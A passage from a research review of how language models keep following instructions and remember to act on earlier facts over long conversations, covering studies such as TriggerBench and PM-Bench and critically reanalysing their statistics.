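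This fits the idea that imitation causes some of the decline in longer tests, but ten turns may be too few for a decline to appear. The rules, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, were also very hard. On average, models passed 33 percent of tasks with one rule and 12.5 percent with three. Their success rate on each rule barely changed, so the extra rules mainly gave them more chances to fail.

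In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested eight rules that applied to every reply as models investigated a simulated server fault. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every scored reply, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 20 percent at turn 25.

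Gamage concludes that models follow bans less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements, and thinks this happens mainly because the growing text draws attention away from the rules. Gamage also considers whether models imitate their earlier replies. Each incident number is an example for the next reply, whereas a reply without bullet points contains nothing obvious to copy. If a model does use bullet points, it could copy them in later replies. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

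The results also don't support such a broad claim about bans. Even at turn 25, Mistral almost never broke the bans on the word "however" and on the first person. Gemma 4 31B obeyed all eight rules almost perfectly throughout. Qwen 3.5 usually failed to end its replies with a fixed tag, although that rule was a requirement rather than a ban. Bullet points may have been hard to avoid because the scored reply was always a detailed report on the fault.

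Evidence from real use also shows more failures late in conversations. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that in coding conversations of more than four turns, 27 percent of failures to follow instructions came in the last fifth of the conversation and 16 percent in the first. But users had usually given more instructions by then, so there were more to break. The decline isn't always gradual. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), compliance under pressure from users fell early and levelled off after the second turn, even though the models' answers kept growing more complex.

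### Rules that apply only under a condition

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, compared conditional rules with other kinds. They call it *state integrity collapse* when a model can still repeat a rule but has stopped applying it. Each test conversation contains one lasting instruction of one of five types, followed by questions on related topics that don't repeat the instruction. They tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 25 replies per model for each type.

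The main measure, *strict joint retention*, gives a reply one point if it both answers the current question and obeys the lasting instruction, and zero otherwise. A model's score is its average over all types and turns. This suits a company that needs both from an assistant, but the score doesn't separate failures of memory from ordinary bad answers. In a smaller check of ten replies per model, DeepSeek V4 Flash obeyed the instruction every time but completed the current request only half the time, so it scored 50 percent.

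The table gives the averages reported in the text of the paper, with the number of failures that each implies.

| Type of instruction | What the model must do | Failures in 175 replies | Strict joint retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | Apply a policy only when its condition holds | 20 | 88.6% |
| Role or persona | Keep up a character or style | 18 | 89.7% |
| Numerical | Keep to a count or limit | 15 | 91.4% |
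| Format | Keep to a layout | 15 | 91.4% |
| Factual memory | Use a fact or preference given earlier | 11 | 93.7% |

Logical rules rank last, but only two replies behind persona rules and five behind format and numerical rules. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The paper also gives a second set of averages, 83.5 percent for logical rules and 95.2 percent for persona rules. This set doesn't fit the design, because a score based on 25 replies has to be a multiple of 4 percent, and many of the scores behind these averages, such as 90.4 percent, are not. The first set is probably correct, since it matches exactly the 79 failures that Zhu and Yuan report among 875 replies.

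Their follow-up tests don't show a special weakness in logical rules either. In a check with 14 replies for each type of rule, models obeyed the rule in 13 replies under logical rules, 10 under numerical rules and 10 under persona rules. Another test ran six models to turn 50 with numerical, format and logical rules. Seven of the 72 replies at turn 50 broke their rule. Five of those seven involved counting something within the reply, so at most two of the 48 replies under format and logical rules broke theirs.

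These results aren't very reassuring about the airline assistant, because the logical rules were probably unlike the animal rule. Zhu and Yuan's example is "Never recommend any product priced above $50". This rule applies when the model itself chooses a product to recommend, so the model doesn't have to notice a passing remark from the user. Zhu and Yuan also tell the model, in their standard wording, that its instructions "apply to every response", which is closer to an always-on rule.

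Average retention barely changed between turn 3 (90.9 percent) and turn 12 (90.0 percent). It fell further in a smaller test of three models, where GPT-5.4 went from 96 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent at turn 50. Retention also varied far more between models than between types of rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures, yet it was the best of the 14 models at format rules in the test by Xu and colleagues, so a model's rank on one such test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

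To check whether models had lost the rule, Zhu and Yuan copied each failed conversation up to the point of failure and asked the model to list its current instructions. The model stated the rule correctly in 70 of the 79 cases. Storage failures were therefore rare, but the check can't distinguish trigger failures from action failures. A model can also fail to restate a rule it still has. In the ten-reply check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed its rule six times but restated it only once. In at least one of these cases, it refused to reveal the rule.

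Earlier evidence suggests that conditions make rules harder to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real applications of AI agents and found that models followed conditional instructions less often than unconditional ones, possibly because they misjudged whether the condition held. The models it tested are now old, and the conditional instructions may also have asked for harder things.

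Such comparisons are scarce partly because they are hard to score. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of automated judges, excludes conditional instructions. If a reply doesn't contain the conditional action, a judge can't determine from the reply alone whether the model overlooked the rule or was right not to apply it.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) includes tasks in which the correct response is to withhold an action. In one, a model handles quality problems for a drug company. Over a dozen turns, it receives a screenshot of a temperature reading, an unsigned draft report and a manager's verbal prompting, none of which is enough to trigger a quarantine. Then a user asks for a list of quarantine actions to forward to the supply team. The model should instead report the current state and what is still missing. This tests for false alarms under pressure, which a score for rules that apply on every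 turn can't measure.

### Rules from users and rules in system prompts

An airline would put its animal rule in the system prompt, but most of these tests put their rules elsewhere.

| Test | Where the rules appear | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Canaverde and colleagues | User messages | 50 |
| *StateWise* | User messages | 4 to 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, format rules | User messages | 4 to 10 |
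| Xu and colleagues, rules about content and style | User messages, with a system prompt in 529 of 1,471 tasks | 1 to 10 |
| Gamage | A file that the model reads at turn 2 | 5 to 25 |
| Zhu and Yuan | A user message according to the main text, but a system prompt according to the appendix | 3 to 12, with some tests up to 50 |

Whether a rule comes from the system prompt or from a user could matter because developers train models to give system prompts priority over users, and the system prompt has a fixed place at the start of the context. A user's rule can also look like part of a finished request. Results for users' rules may therefore understate how reliably models follow system prompts.

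Direct evidence on system prompts is more limited. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites studies in which the prompts' effects were unstable over several turns. Li and colleagues (2024) found that the effects declined over eight rounds, but they tested much weaker models than today's and rules that always applied. Xu and colleagues tested current models on tasks with system prompts, but they analyzed conversation length only for format rules, which came from users.

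*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations where the rules and topics kept changing. Differences between models became clearer as the conversations went on, and GPT-5 was the most stable. A system prompt can also affect how well models follow rules that users give. In the 2025 version of the paper, removing the system prompt, which described the task in general terms, hurt Gemini 3 Pro the most but slightly improved Llama 4's stability.

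Some apparent lapses come from unclear wording. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used system prompts to set goals for agents that had a budget to invest. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when the prompt spelt out that it had to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. The wording made less difference to the other models. An airline could have the same trouble with an instruction about "travelling with an animal" if it doesn't specify whether the phrase covers an animal flying as cargo.

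Models can also fail to follow a system prompt at the start of a conversation if it contains too many rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write a short essay following 10 to 160 rules, placed either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 80 rules in either place, no model wrote an essay that obeyed all of them.

None of these tests puts a conditional rule in the system prompt and varies only the turn when its trigger arrives, so they can't show whether the spaniel message would work better at turn 5 than at turn 60.

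### Asking a model to rehearse its rules

If the preparatory account applied to language models, restating their rules before each reply might help them follow those rules. In people, such rehearsal would be a form of monitoring. *StateWise* tested this kind of reminder with Llama-3.1-8B, in conversations where users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules.

Without rehearsal, the share of rules in force that the model followed fell from 88.7 percent at the first turn to 65.3 percent at the eighth, a steep drop for such short conversations. Later turns also tended to come after more additions and changes to the rules, so the length of the conversation may not be the main cause.

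Writing out the rules first lowered compliance, as mentioned earlier, and it also made the model follow more of the withdrawn rules:

| Measure | Answering directly | Writing out the rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules followed | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Conversations without an error | 27.5% | 8.8% |

In its faulty lists, the model left out rules, confused one kind of rule with another and included rules it had made up from the content of the task. Its list of withdrawn rules was always empty. The model was therefore preparing for the wrong rules, like a student in Smith's experiment who keeps repeating *rope* when her target is *rake*. Having to write the lists in JSON may have made them harder to get right.

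This is evidence against relying on a small, untrained model to write its own reminders, but accurate reminders did help. When a program compiled an accurate list of current rules and added it to each user message, the same model followed 87.7 percent of them on a second set of conversations, compared with 79.9 percent without the list. Current frontier models would probably make far fewer mistakes in their lists, but *StateWise* tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

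The researchers then trained Llama to write accurate lists and to answer in line with them. After this training, 92 percent of its lists were exactly right in conversations that used familiar types of rule, compared with about half in the second set, which included unfamiliar types. In that second set, it followed 85.3 percent of current rules, up from 79.9 percent, but also 24.6 percent of withdrawn ones, up from 13.0 percent. The model could identify that a rule had ended and still follow it, a mistake similar to the commission errors that Scullin and colleagues found in people.

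A further round of training used pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other was correct, and the training made correct replies more likely. This cut the share of withdrawn rules that the model followed to 9.4 percent. Its lists became no more accurate, so the improvement came from acting on the lists rather than from remembering better.

Writing the lists helped once the model had learned to do it. After the first round of training, it followed 93.7 percent of current rules in the familiar conversations when it wrote a list and 85.5 percent when it didn't. But another version of the model, trained on the same kinds of conversation without lists, reached 89.7 percent in those conversations and did slightly better than the list-writing version in the second set. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice in following changing rules.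 The full training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, the set of single prompts from which Mittal took his rules, from 72.5 to 66.0 percent.

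## TriggerBench: triggers that arrive long after the rule

*TriggerBench*, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests information that has to wait for its trigger. Each conversation includes a fact or rule near the start, moves on to other matters, and ends with a message that makes the fact or rule important. The model passes if it then brings it up unasked. The benchmark has 488 scenarios in five groups:

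| Group | Scenarios | Early message | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed situations | 108 | My cello is in the boot of the taxi | I've arrived |
| Times | 143 | These samples have to go in the centrifuge in 45 minutes | I'm off to lunch |
| Rules | 133 | I mustn't place any takeaway order over $50 | Order me the $85 sushi platter |
| Interrupted tasks | 56 | I'll get back to this performance review once we've solved my cousin's maths problem | He understands it now |
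| Safe coding | 48 | I've switched off the administrator check while I debug | Release the software |

In the cello scenario, a user on the way to a lesson mentions that her cello is in the boot because it was too big for the back seat. Half an hour later she writes that she has arrived and is getting out. The assistant should remind her to take the cello. In a second version, the same message also asks whether she should buy her teacher flowers from a nearby florist. In a third, the driver has already reminded her about the cello, so the assistant should not mention it.

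Every scenario has the first two versions. Only the changed-situation, rule and safe-coding scenarios have the third, for a total of 1,265 tasks. GPT-4o judges whether each reply gives the reminder. For example, "Don't forget your cello!" counts as a reminder, but a friendly welcome doesn't. On a sample of 104 replies, GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of each of two human annotators at least 93 percent of the time.

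Except in coding tasks, the models get some help from the system prompt, which tells them to look out for forgotten objects, approaching times, broken rules and unfinished tasks, and that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget. This amounts to a general instruction to monitor, and it doesn't name specific objects such as a cello.

### Recalling the fact and acting on it

For four of the groups, Zhang and colleagues also ended the same conversations with a direct question, such as "Where did you put the laptop charger?" GPT-4o answered at least 98 percent of these questions correctly, even after 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder unasked more than 90 percent of the time when the conversation contained only the early exchange and the trigger, but less than 40 percent at 100,000 tokens. A version of the open model Qwen3-235B that reasons before it replies fell from 96 to 44 percent.

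Much of GPT-4o's decline had already happened in the standard conversations, which average 16 messages and 2,500 tokens. It gave only 63 percent of the reminders there.

The selection of scenarios exaggerates this early fall. Zhang and colleagues kept a scenario only if GPT-4.1 could handle it with everything between the early message and the trigger removed, so scores on these shortened conversations were bound to be high. They checked the direct questions on the full 2,500-token conversations, which favours recall over unprompted reminders in a comparison at that length. But neither check explains why recall stayed level from 2,500 to 100,000 tokens while unprompted reminders kept falling.

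Storage failure can't explain the fall, because the model could still report the fact when asked directly. However, the direct question both asks the model to recall something and names the laptop charger, while the trigger does neither. A vaguer question, such as "Did I mention anything earlier that matters now?", would ask for recall without naming the charger, which would show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

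Other tests find similar gaps. In *We Are What We Remember*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that play a character over many conversations. When they put the relevant memories in the prompt, the model answered 97 percent of direct questions but used the memories in only 51 percent of the situations that called for them. It used memories of users' personal preferences in only 20 percent of such situations. Unlike *TriggerBench*, the study did not match questions and situations one to one.

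In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, an updated version of *Models Recall What They Violate*, Kruthof (2026) had users press seven models to make research proposals more ambitious. The models restated their constraints with 97 percent accuracy. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one ranged from 8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The range was 42 to 99 percent with GPT-5.4 as judge, so the levels are uncertain. Because these constraints applied throughout, the models had no trigger to miss, which makes action failure the more likely explanation.

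### Triggers that repeat the rule's words

GPT-4o's reminders about rules hardly declined, and it still gave about 90 percent of them at 100,000 tokens. The triggers in this group tend to repeat the rule's words. For example, a user with a limit on takeaway orders asks to place an order for 85 dollars. Only 5 percent of the rules share no content word with their trigger, compared with at least 94 percent of the pairs for changed situations, times and interrupted tasks.

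The result fits the way attention works, because shared words should help a query find a distant key. It also resembles the advantage of focal cues in people, but the analogy is loose. As Laera and colleagues note, a cue is focal because of overlap in processing, which need not involve shared wording. A model has to process "I've arrived" to answer it, just as it has to process the sushi order, so the arrival is not clearly nonfocal by that standard. But the arrival has no link to the cello, because the user never said what she wanted to remember when she arrived.

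A closer human parallel is the strength of the association between a cue and an action. *Sleep-dependent prospective memory consolidation is impaired with aging* describes a task in which some cues are related to their actions, such as "phone" and unplugging earphones, and others are not, such as "mirror" and closing a book. Related cues are more likely to bring the action to mind spontaneously.

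The rules also differ from the other groups in ways besides wording. The user who orders sushi asks the assistant to help her break her own limit, whereas the user in the taxi asks for nothing. Shared words aren't always necessary, either. In the standard conversations, GPT-4.1 gave 96 percent of the reminders about interrupted tasks, the same as for rules. At 40,000 tokens, it gave 73 percent of the reminders about interrupted tasks and 90 percent of those about rules, so shared wording may matter mainly when the trigger comes long after the instruction.

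*TriggerBench* can't isolate the effect of wording because it doesn't include pairs of cases that differ only in the trigger's wording, such as "I'm travelling with an animal" and "my spaniel is coming too" in the airline example.

### When the user asks for a reminder

The users in these scenarios mostly don't ask for reminders, whereas an airline's rule is an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this difference matters with GPT-4.1 by adding a request to the early message and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. For example, a user with a spending limit also asks the assistant to stop her if she tries to break it. The added requests never reveal what the trigger will be.

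The table shows the percentage of reminders that GPT-4.1 gave.

| Group | Trigger | Not requested, 2,500 tokens | Not requested, 40,000 tokens | Requested, 2,500 tokens | Requested, 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Alone | 96.2 | 90.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Rules | With another request | 64.7 | 57.1 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Changed situations | Alone | 57.4 | 31.5 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Changed situations | With another request | 25.0 | 13.0 | 60.2 | 40.7 |
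| Times | Alone | 58.7 | 25.9 | 81.1 | 58.0 |
| Times | With another request | 35.0 | 15.4 | 51.0 | 32.9 |
| Interrupted tasks | Alone | 96.4 | 73.2 | 98.2 | 89.3 |
| Interrupted tasks | With another request | 23.2 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 23.2 |

The explicit rules are the closest match to an airline's standing instructions. When the trigger came alone, GPT-4.1 missed one of 133 reminders at 2,500 tokens and two at 40,000. It missed 17 and 22 at those lengths when the user asked for something else in the same message. For rules like these, a competing request causes far more misses than tens of thousands of tokens of other conversation. That matters for the airline because a customer is likely to mention her spaniel while asking about something else.

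"My spaniel is coming too" shares no important word with the animal rule, so the figures for changed situations may be a better guide to how a model would handle that message. Even with an explicit request, GPT-4.1 gave only 81 percent of the reminders in those situations at 40,000 tokens, and 41 percent when the user also asked for something else. The airline should do somewhat better because its rule names the kind of event to watch for.

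An explicit request could help in two ways. It could strengthen the link between the fact and the later situation, much as an if-then plan does for people. It could also make clear that a reminder is welcome. If a model detected the cello but left it out because mentioning it might seem rude, that would be an action failure, which permission alone could fix.

Asking for reminders made unnecessary ones only a little more common. In the standard conversations about changed situations, GPT-4.1 correctly gave no reminder 73 percent of the time after an explicit request and 82 percent of the time without a request. Asking made no difference for rules.

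### A second request in the same message

Every model that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse when there were competing requests. The next table gives results for the standard conversations, and its last column shows how often a model was right not to give a reminder.

| Model | Trigger alone | With another request | Correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
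| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 68.7% | 35.7% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 96.7% | 87.7% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

The trigger's wording stays the same when the second request follows it, so the request must cause the drop. Gemma3-27B, a small open model, lost 8 points while GPT-4.1 lost 37, so capability alone doesn't explain the size of the drop.

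Zhang and colleagues compare this to people doing two tasks at once. But McGuire and Gutzwiller note that in people, only a very demanding second task stopped a cue from bringing back an intention. A question about flowers is easy for any of these models. A likelier explanation is that the request gives the model something else to say. "I've arrived" calls for little in reply, so the model may add a mention of the cello. When there is also a question to answer, the model can write a complete reply without mentioning it.

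If so, thinking before answering should help, and it did. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 8 points when the trigger came alone and by 27 when a request came with it. Making people wait before they answered had a similar effect in Loft and Remington's tone experiment, though later attempts to replicate it had mixed results.

The benchmark scores only the final reply, so it can't show whether the model failed to recall the cello or recalled it and left it out. The open Qwen model's reasoning might show which happened.

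### Reminders that nobody needs

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning gave 98 percent of the reminders that clean triggers called for, but it kept silent in only 44 percent of the cases where a reminder was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with strong reasoning may develop a habit of always reminding. The GPT-5.2 results don't support blaming reasoning itself, because the model kept silent in only 43 percent of those cases without it. The model gave too many reminders at every setting, and reasoning helped it give more of the ones that were needed.

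This problem is hard to see in the overall score because 976 of the 1,265 tasks call for a reminder. An assistant that gave the relevant reminder every time, needed or not, would score 77 percent. Only GPT-5.2 with medium or high reasoning beat that. If clean triggers and cases that call for silence counted equally, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning would score 71 percent and GPT-4o would score 73.

Some of these false alarms are mild. Few people would mind hearing about the cello from both the driver and the assistant, and the system prompt encourages reminders. The judge also accepts loosely worded reminders, which helps a model when a reminder is due and counts against it when none is.

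A rule can be relevant before it is time to act on it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share some slides once they are approved. A later discussion of revisions may remind the assistant of the request, but sending the slides before approval would be a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct both kinds of error by changing the system prompt on a sample of 260 tasks. They warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms carried heavy penalties. This raised its rate of correct silence from 42 to 55 percent, but lowered its reminder rate from 92 to 57 percent on tasks where the user also asked for something else. They told GPT-4o to remind the user at the slightest hint of relevance. This raised its reminder rate after clean triggers from 60 to 88 percent, but lowered its rate of correct silence from 88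 to 53 percent.

With the new instruction, which contained no information about cellos or centrifuges, GPT-4o gave more than two-thirds of the reminders it had previously missed. It must have been able to find the relevant facts from the trigger and needed only a stronger instruction to look for them or mention them. In people, the decision-control model would describe this as a lower threshold for the intention, which likewise brings more false alarms.

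*The Effect of Implementation Intentions on Prospective Memory Commission Errors* gives several possible explanations for why people act on cancelled intentions, one of which is that they are still monitoring for the old cue. That explanation fits *TriggerBench*, where the models had instructions to keep watching. But GPT-5.2 gave many needless reminders even when its instructions discouraged them.

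Another test does link reasoning to false alarms. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave models questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answer "walk", even though the car has to be there. The researchers paired each question with a version in which the requirement didn't apply. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 3 points higher on the original questions than on the altered ones. With reasoning, the gap was 57 points, because the model applied the requirement where it didn't belong. Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from 28 points to 85. Allowing 16,384 tokens of reasoning instead of 256 made almost no difference.

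These questions fit in a single short prompt, so the models had nothing to remember. Still, the contrast with GPT-5.2 in *TriggerBench* shows that the effect of reasoning on false alarms depends on the model or the task.

Newer models also have trouble choosing the moment. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch video from a user's point of view and can draw on a year of memories. An assistant succeeded only if it spoke once, at the right time, with the right reminder. GPT-5.3-Chat succeeded on 96 percent of clips when it received the relevant memory only at the right moment, but on 38 percent when it could see the same memory throughout and had to choose the moment itself. The first figure overstates the model's ability, since the memory's appearance was itself a signal to speak. But the second shows that keeping the right information in view doesn't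 ensure that a model uses it at the right time.

### Searching a memory store or keeping facts in view

Many assistants store parts of a conversation and search for the ones most similar to the latest message, rather than rereading the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared using the full conversation with a plain search of this kind and with three memory systems. GPT-4.1 wrote the replies in every case.

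| What GPT-4.1 received | Trigger alone | With another request | Correctly silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Plain search | 68.9% | 27.9% | 62.6% |
| A-MEM | 51.0% | 23.0% | 56.4% |
| Mem0 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 55.7% |
| Letta-Sim | 75.2% | 53.9% | 54.7% |

Search works badly when the trigger doesn't resemble the stored fact. In one scenario, a user mentions that she and her partner always drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 p.m. Later, absorbed in sorting her camera files, she asks what time it is. Plain search returned six messages about photography and none about the toast, so the assistant told her it was 4:35 and praised her progress with the photos without mentioning the toast.

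Letta-Sim, a simplified version of the memory system Letta, did remind her. After each turn, a language model decides whether to copy anything into a block of up to 2,000 characters that stays in the prompt. In the scenarios about times, that block contained the necessary fact in 93 percent of cases with a clean trigger, while plain search found it in 57 percent. When the trigger came with another request, plain search found the fact in only 15 percent of cases, because the added request made the message resemble the stored fact even less.

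Zhang and colleagues liken the block to the way people actively maintain an intention. The comparison is reasonable as a description of the software, but the full conversation also kept the fact in the prompt, word for word. Letta-Sim's advantage came from making the fact prominent in a much shorter text, and it depended on recognising in advance which facts would matter. An appointment looks worth noting, but the location of luggage often doesn't. The block contained the necessary fact in only 33 percent of the scenarios about changed situations.

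Letta-Sim was also much worse than the full conversation at keeping silent. This could happen if the block still lists the cello after the driver has mentioned it, but the published results don't show how often this was the cause.

### Does hard reasoning use up a model's capacity?

Zhang and colleagues also propose using reminders to measure how much reasoning capacity a model has to spare. They paired each of 100 scenarios with each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, for 3,000 combinations, and placed the problem between the early message and the trigger. Qwen3-235B solved the problem with reasoning and then had to respond to the trigger.

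The model gave fewer reminders after problems that required more reasoning. The rate fell from about 76 percent after 3,000 tokens of reasoning to about 40 percent after 50,000. But the researchers had altered the software to keep all this reasoning in the conversation, so longer reasoning also put more text between the early message and the trigger. *TriggerBench*'s other results show that added text is enough to reduce reminders.

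Longer inputs can make a model less accurate even when it can still find the information it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the information in a problem and the question about it. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy fell by 24 percent. Accuracy also dropped when the added text was blank space, and when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the added text. They tested small or older models, and several of the larger ones lost only a few points on most tasks.

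Zhang and colleagues' main evidence against an explanation based on length comes from cases with 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The model gave the reminder in 47 percent of the 272 cases where it had solved the problem and in 38 percent of the 143 where it had not. They call this gap statistically robust, but with these numbers a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent, when they reuse the same problems and scenarios. The range is also wide enough that failed attempts may have been longer on average.

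Only the text in a model's context carries over from its earlier effort when it reads the trigger, so even a real gap would not show that hard problems exhaust it. Failed reasoning may be more distracting because it is full of abandoned attempts. Researchers could test this by deleting the reasoning and keeping only the answer. If the model then no longer gives fewer reminders after hard problems, the reasoning text was responsible for the gap.

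The experiment is more useful as a test of whether a pending intention makes other work harder, which Smith measured in people. Qwen3-235B solved 88.8 percent of the mathematics problems when the conversation included one of the early messages and 90.7 percent when it didn't. The second figure comes from only 150 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance, and the comparison could have missed a real loss of several points. The results show no sign of a large drop in accuracy, at least when the model had been given a fact without being told exactly how to use it.

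### How far the results apply to system prompts

*TriggerBench* puts its facts and rules in users' messages, mostly as remarks that don't ask the assistant to do anything. A deployer's rule usually specifies when it applies and has the extra authority of a system prompt, both of which should make the assistant more likely to follow it. The results for facts that users mention in passing, including GPT-4o's fall to below 40 percent, are therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would miss a rule in its system prompt.

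One disadvantage of a system-prompt rule is that the model normally doesn't reply to it. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o remembered better over long conversations when it wrote its own reply to the early message than when the researchers supplied the reply. Its own reply may have reinforced the fact by repeating it or connecting it with what might happen later, and the airline's rule gets no such reinforcement.

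The way Zhang and colleagues lengthened the conversations also limits what their results show. For rules, times and changed situations, they inserted unrelated dialogues about everyday plans. A real customer of the airline keeps talking about travel, and text on the same subject as a rule competes with the rule more strongly.

The explicit rules come closest to an airline's instructions, but Zhang and colleagues report results for them only from GPT-4.1. The newest model in the benchmark, GPT-5.2, has since been overtaken. With high reasoning at 40,000 tokens, it gave 93 percent of the reminders after clean triggers and 78 percent when another request came with the trigger, although users had not asked for reminders. Newer models may miss very few explicit rules, but no *TriggerBench* results show whether they have also become better at keeping silent.

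## PM-Bench: a simulated week with scheduled checks and to-do lists

Every trigger in *TriggerBench* arrives in a message that the model has to read anyway. In PM-Bench, which Genglin Liu and Saadia Gabriel published in July 2026, the agent discovers about half of the triggers only if it checks a clock, an inbox or some other source. Liu and Gabriel gave agents several kinds of help, including a written to-do list and regular reminders to look around, so their results provide evidence on whether monitoring helps a language model.

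### From a board game to a benchmark

PM-Bench is modelled on Virtual Week, a board game that Rendell and Craik (2000), in *Virtual week and actual week*, designed to study everyday intentions in the laboratory. *Cognitive and neural plasticity in older adults’ prospective memory* (Rose, Rendell and colleagues, 2015) describes a computer version. Players roll a die and move a token around the board, and each circuit is one day. When the token passes an event square, they open a card about an activity such as breakfast or a trip to the library and choose one of three things to do. They must also remember tasks such as taking medication at breakfast. These tasks may recur daily or come up once, and they may depend on an event or on a clock, which the harder levels hide until the player clicks a button.

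Results from the game fit the multiprocess framework. In Rose, Rendell and colleagues (2010), *Age and individual differences in prospective memory during a "virtual week"*, 106 adults played it, and their success depended less on working memory when a task was repeated or had a focal cue. But Rendell and Craik found that younger adults did better in the game, while older adults generally did better on very similar tasks in real life. A simulated week can therefore rank people wrongly on how they perform in real life, and it could do the same to AI systems.

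PM-Bench simulates seven days in 80 steps. Each step gives the agent a short scene, three ways to carry on with the day and a menu of tasks it could perform. In one example, breakfast is being prepared, and the agent can pour coffee, open a note or check the window. The menu includes finishing an intake form and picking up a hold, but the only task due is taking an antibiotic at breakfast.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) breaks down the week's 83 tasks by cue. The cue appears in the scene for 42 tasks, while 26 depend on the hidden clock and 15 on other hidden channels. The agent can query eleven channels, including the clock, email, a calendar and a bank balance. It learns of seven tasks before the day they are due. Messages during the week reschedule six tasks, give three a new cue and cancel two, which leaves 81 to score. Each menu contains three lures,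 which are actions that are never due.

The menu makes PM-Bench easier than Virtual Week in one respect. A player of the board game sees the list of tasks only after clicking a "perform task" button, so she must first remember that there is something to do. PM-Bench shows the agent its open tasks at every step. The agent also learns at the start that this is a test of prospective memory, a fact psychologists often try to hide from participants. An agent that misses a task most likely didn't realise it was due, since the task was on the menu.

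### Scoring a step

The main score, F1, counts misses and false alarms together. Let *TP* be the number of due tasks that the agent selects, *FP* the number of tasks it selects that are not due, and *FN* the number of due tasks that it leaves out. Then

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

Suppose three tasks are due at one step: sending a note about a budget, joining a call that has been moved, and checking in with a manager. An agent that selects the first two has *TP* = 2, *FP* = 0 and *FN* = 1, so its F1 for the step is 4/5, or 80 percent. If it selects the budget note and something irrelevant, it has *TP* = 1, *FP* = 1 and *FN* = 2, and scores 2/5, or 40 percent. PM-Bench adds up the three counts over the whole week before applying the formula. An agent that never acts scores zero, and false alarms greatly lower the score of one that selects everything on the menu.

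As long as the agent chooses one of the three ways to carry on with the day, its choice doesn't affect the score. PM-Bench therefore can't detect the kind of harm to other work that Smith measured in people. It also doesn't penalize queries, so extra checking can lower the score only through the tasks that agents then select.

### Lists, nudges and their false alarms

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4. A plain agent had only the instructions and the record of the week so far. A second version also kept a to-do list, which it rewrote at every step. A third could switch on a nudge that, every 30 or 60 minutes of simulated time, suggested channels worth checking. Two more versions switched the nudge on automatically. The nudges never showed whether anything was due, and even in the automatic versions the agent still had to make the query itself.

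| Setup | Average F1 | Correct selections | False alarms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 358 | 199 | 106 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 358 | 134 | 118 |
| Optional nudges | 65.1% | 398 | 178 | 130 |
| Automatic nudges, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 378 | 422 | 172 |
| Automatic nudges, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 394 | 489 | 203 |

The last three columns are totals for all eight models. The correct selections are a calculation from the published scores. Eight models with 81 tasks each had 648 chances to be right, so *TP* + *FN* = 648, and the formula becomes F1 = 2 × *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + 648). When Liu and Gabriel pooled the plain agents' results, F1 was 59.4 percent with 199 false alarms, which gives 358 correct selections. (The pooled F1 differs slightly from the average in the table, which gives each model equal weight.)

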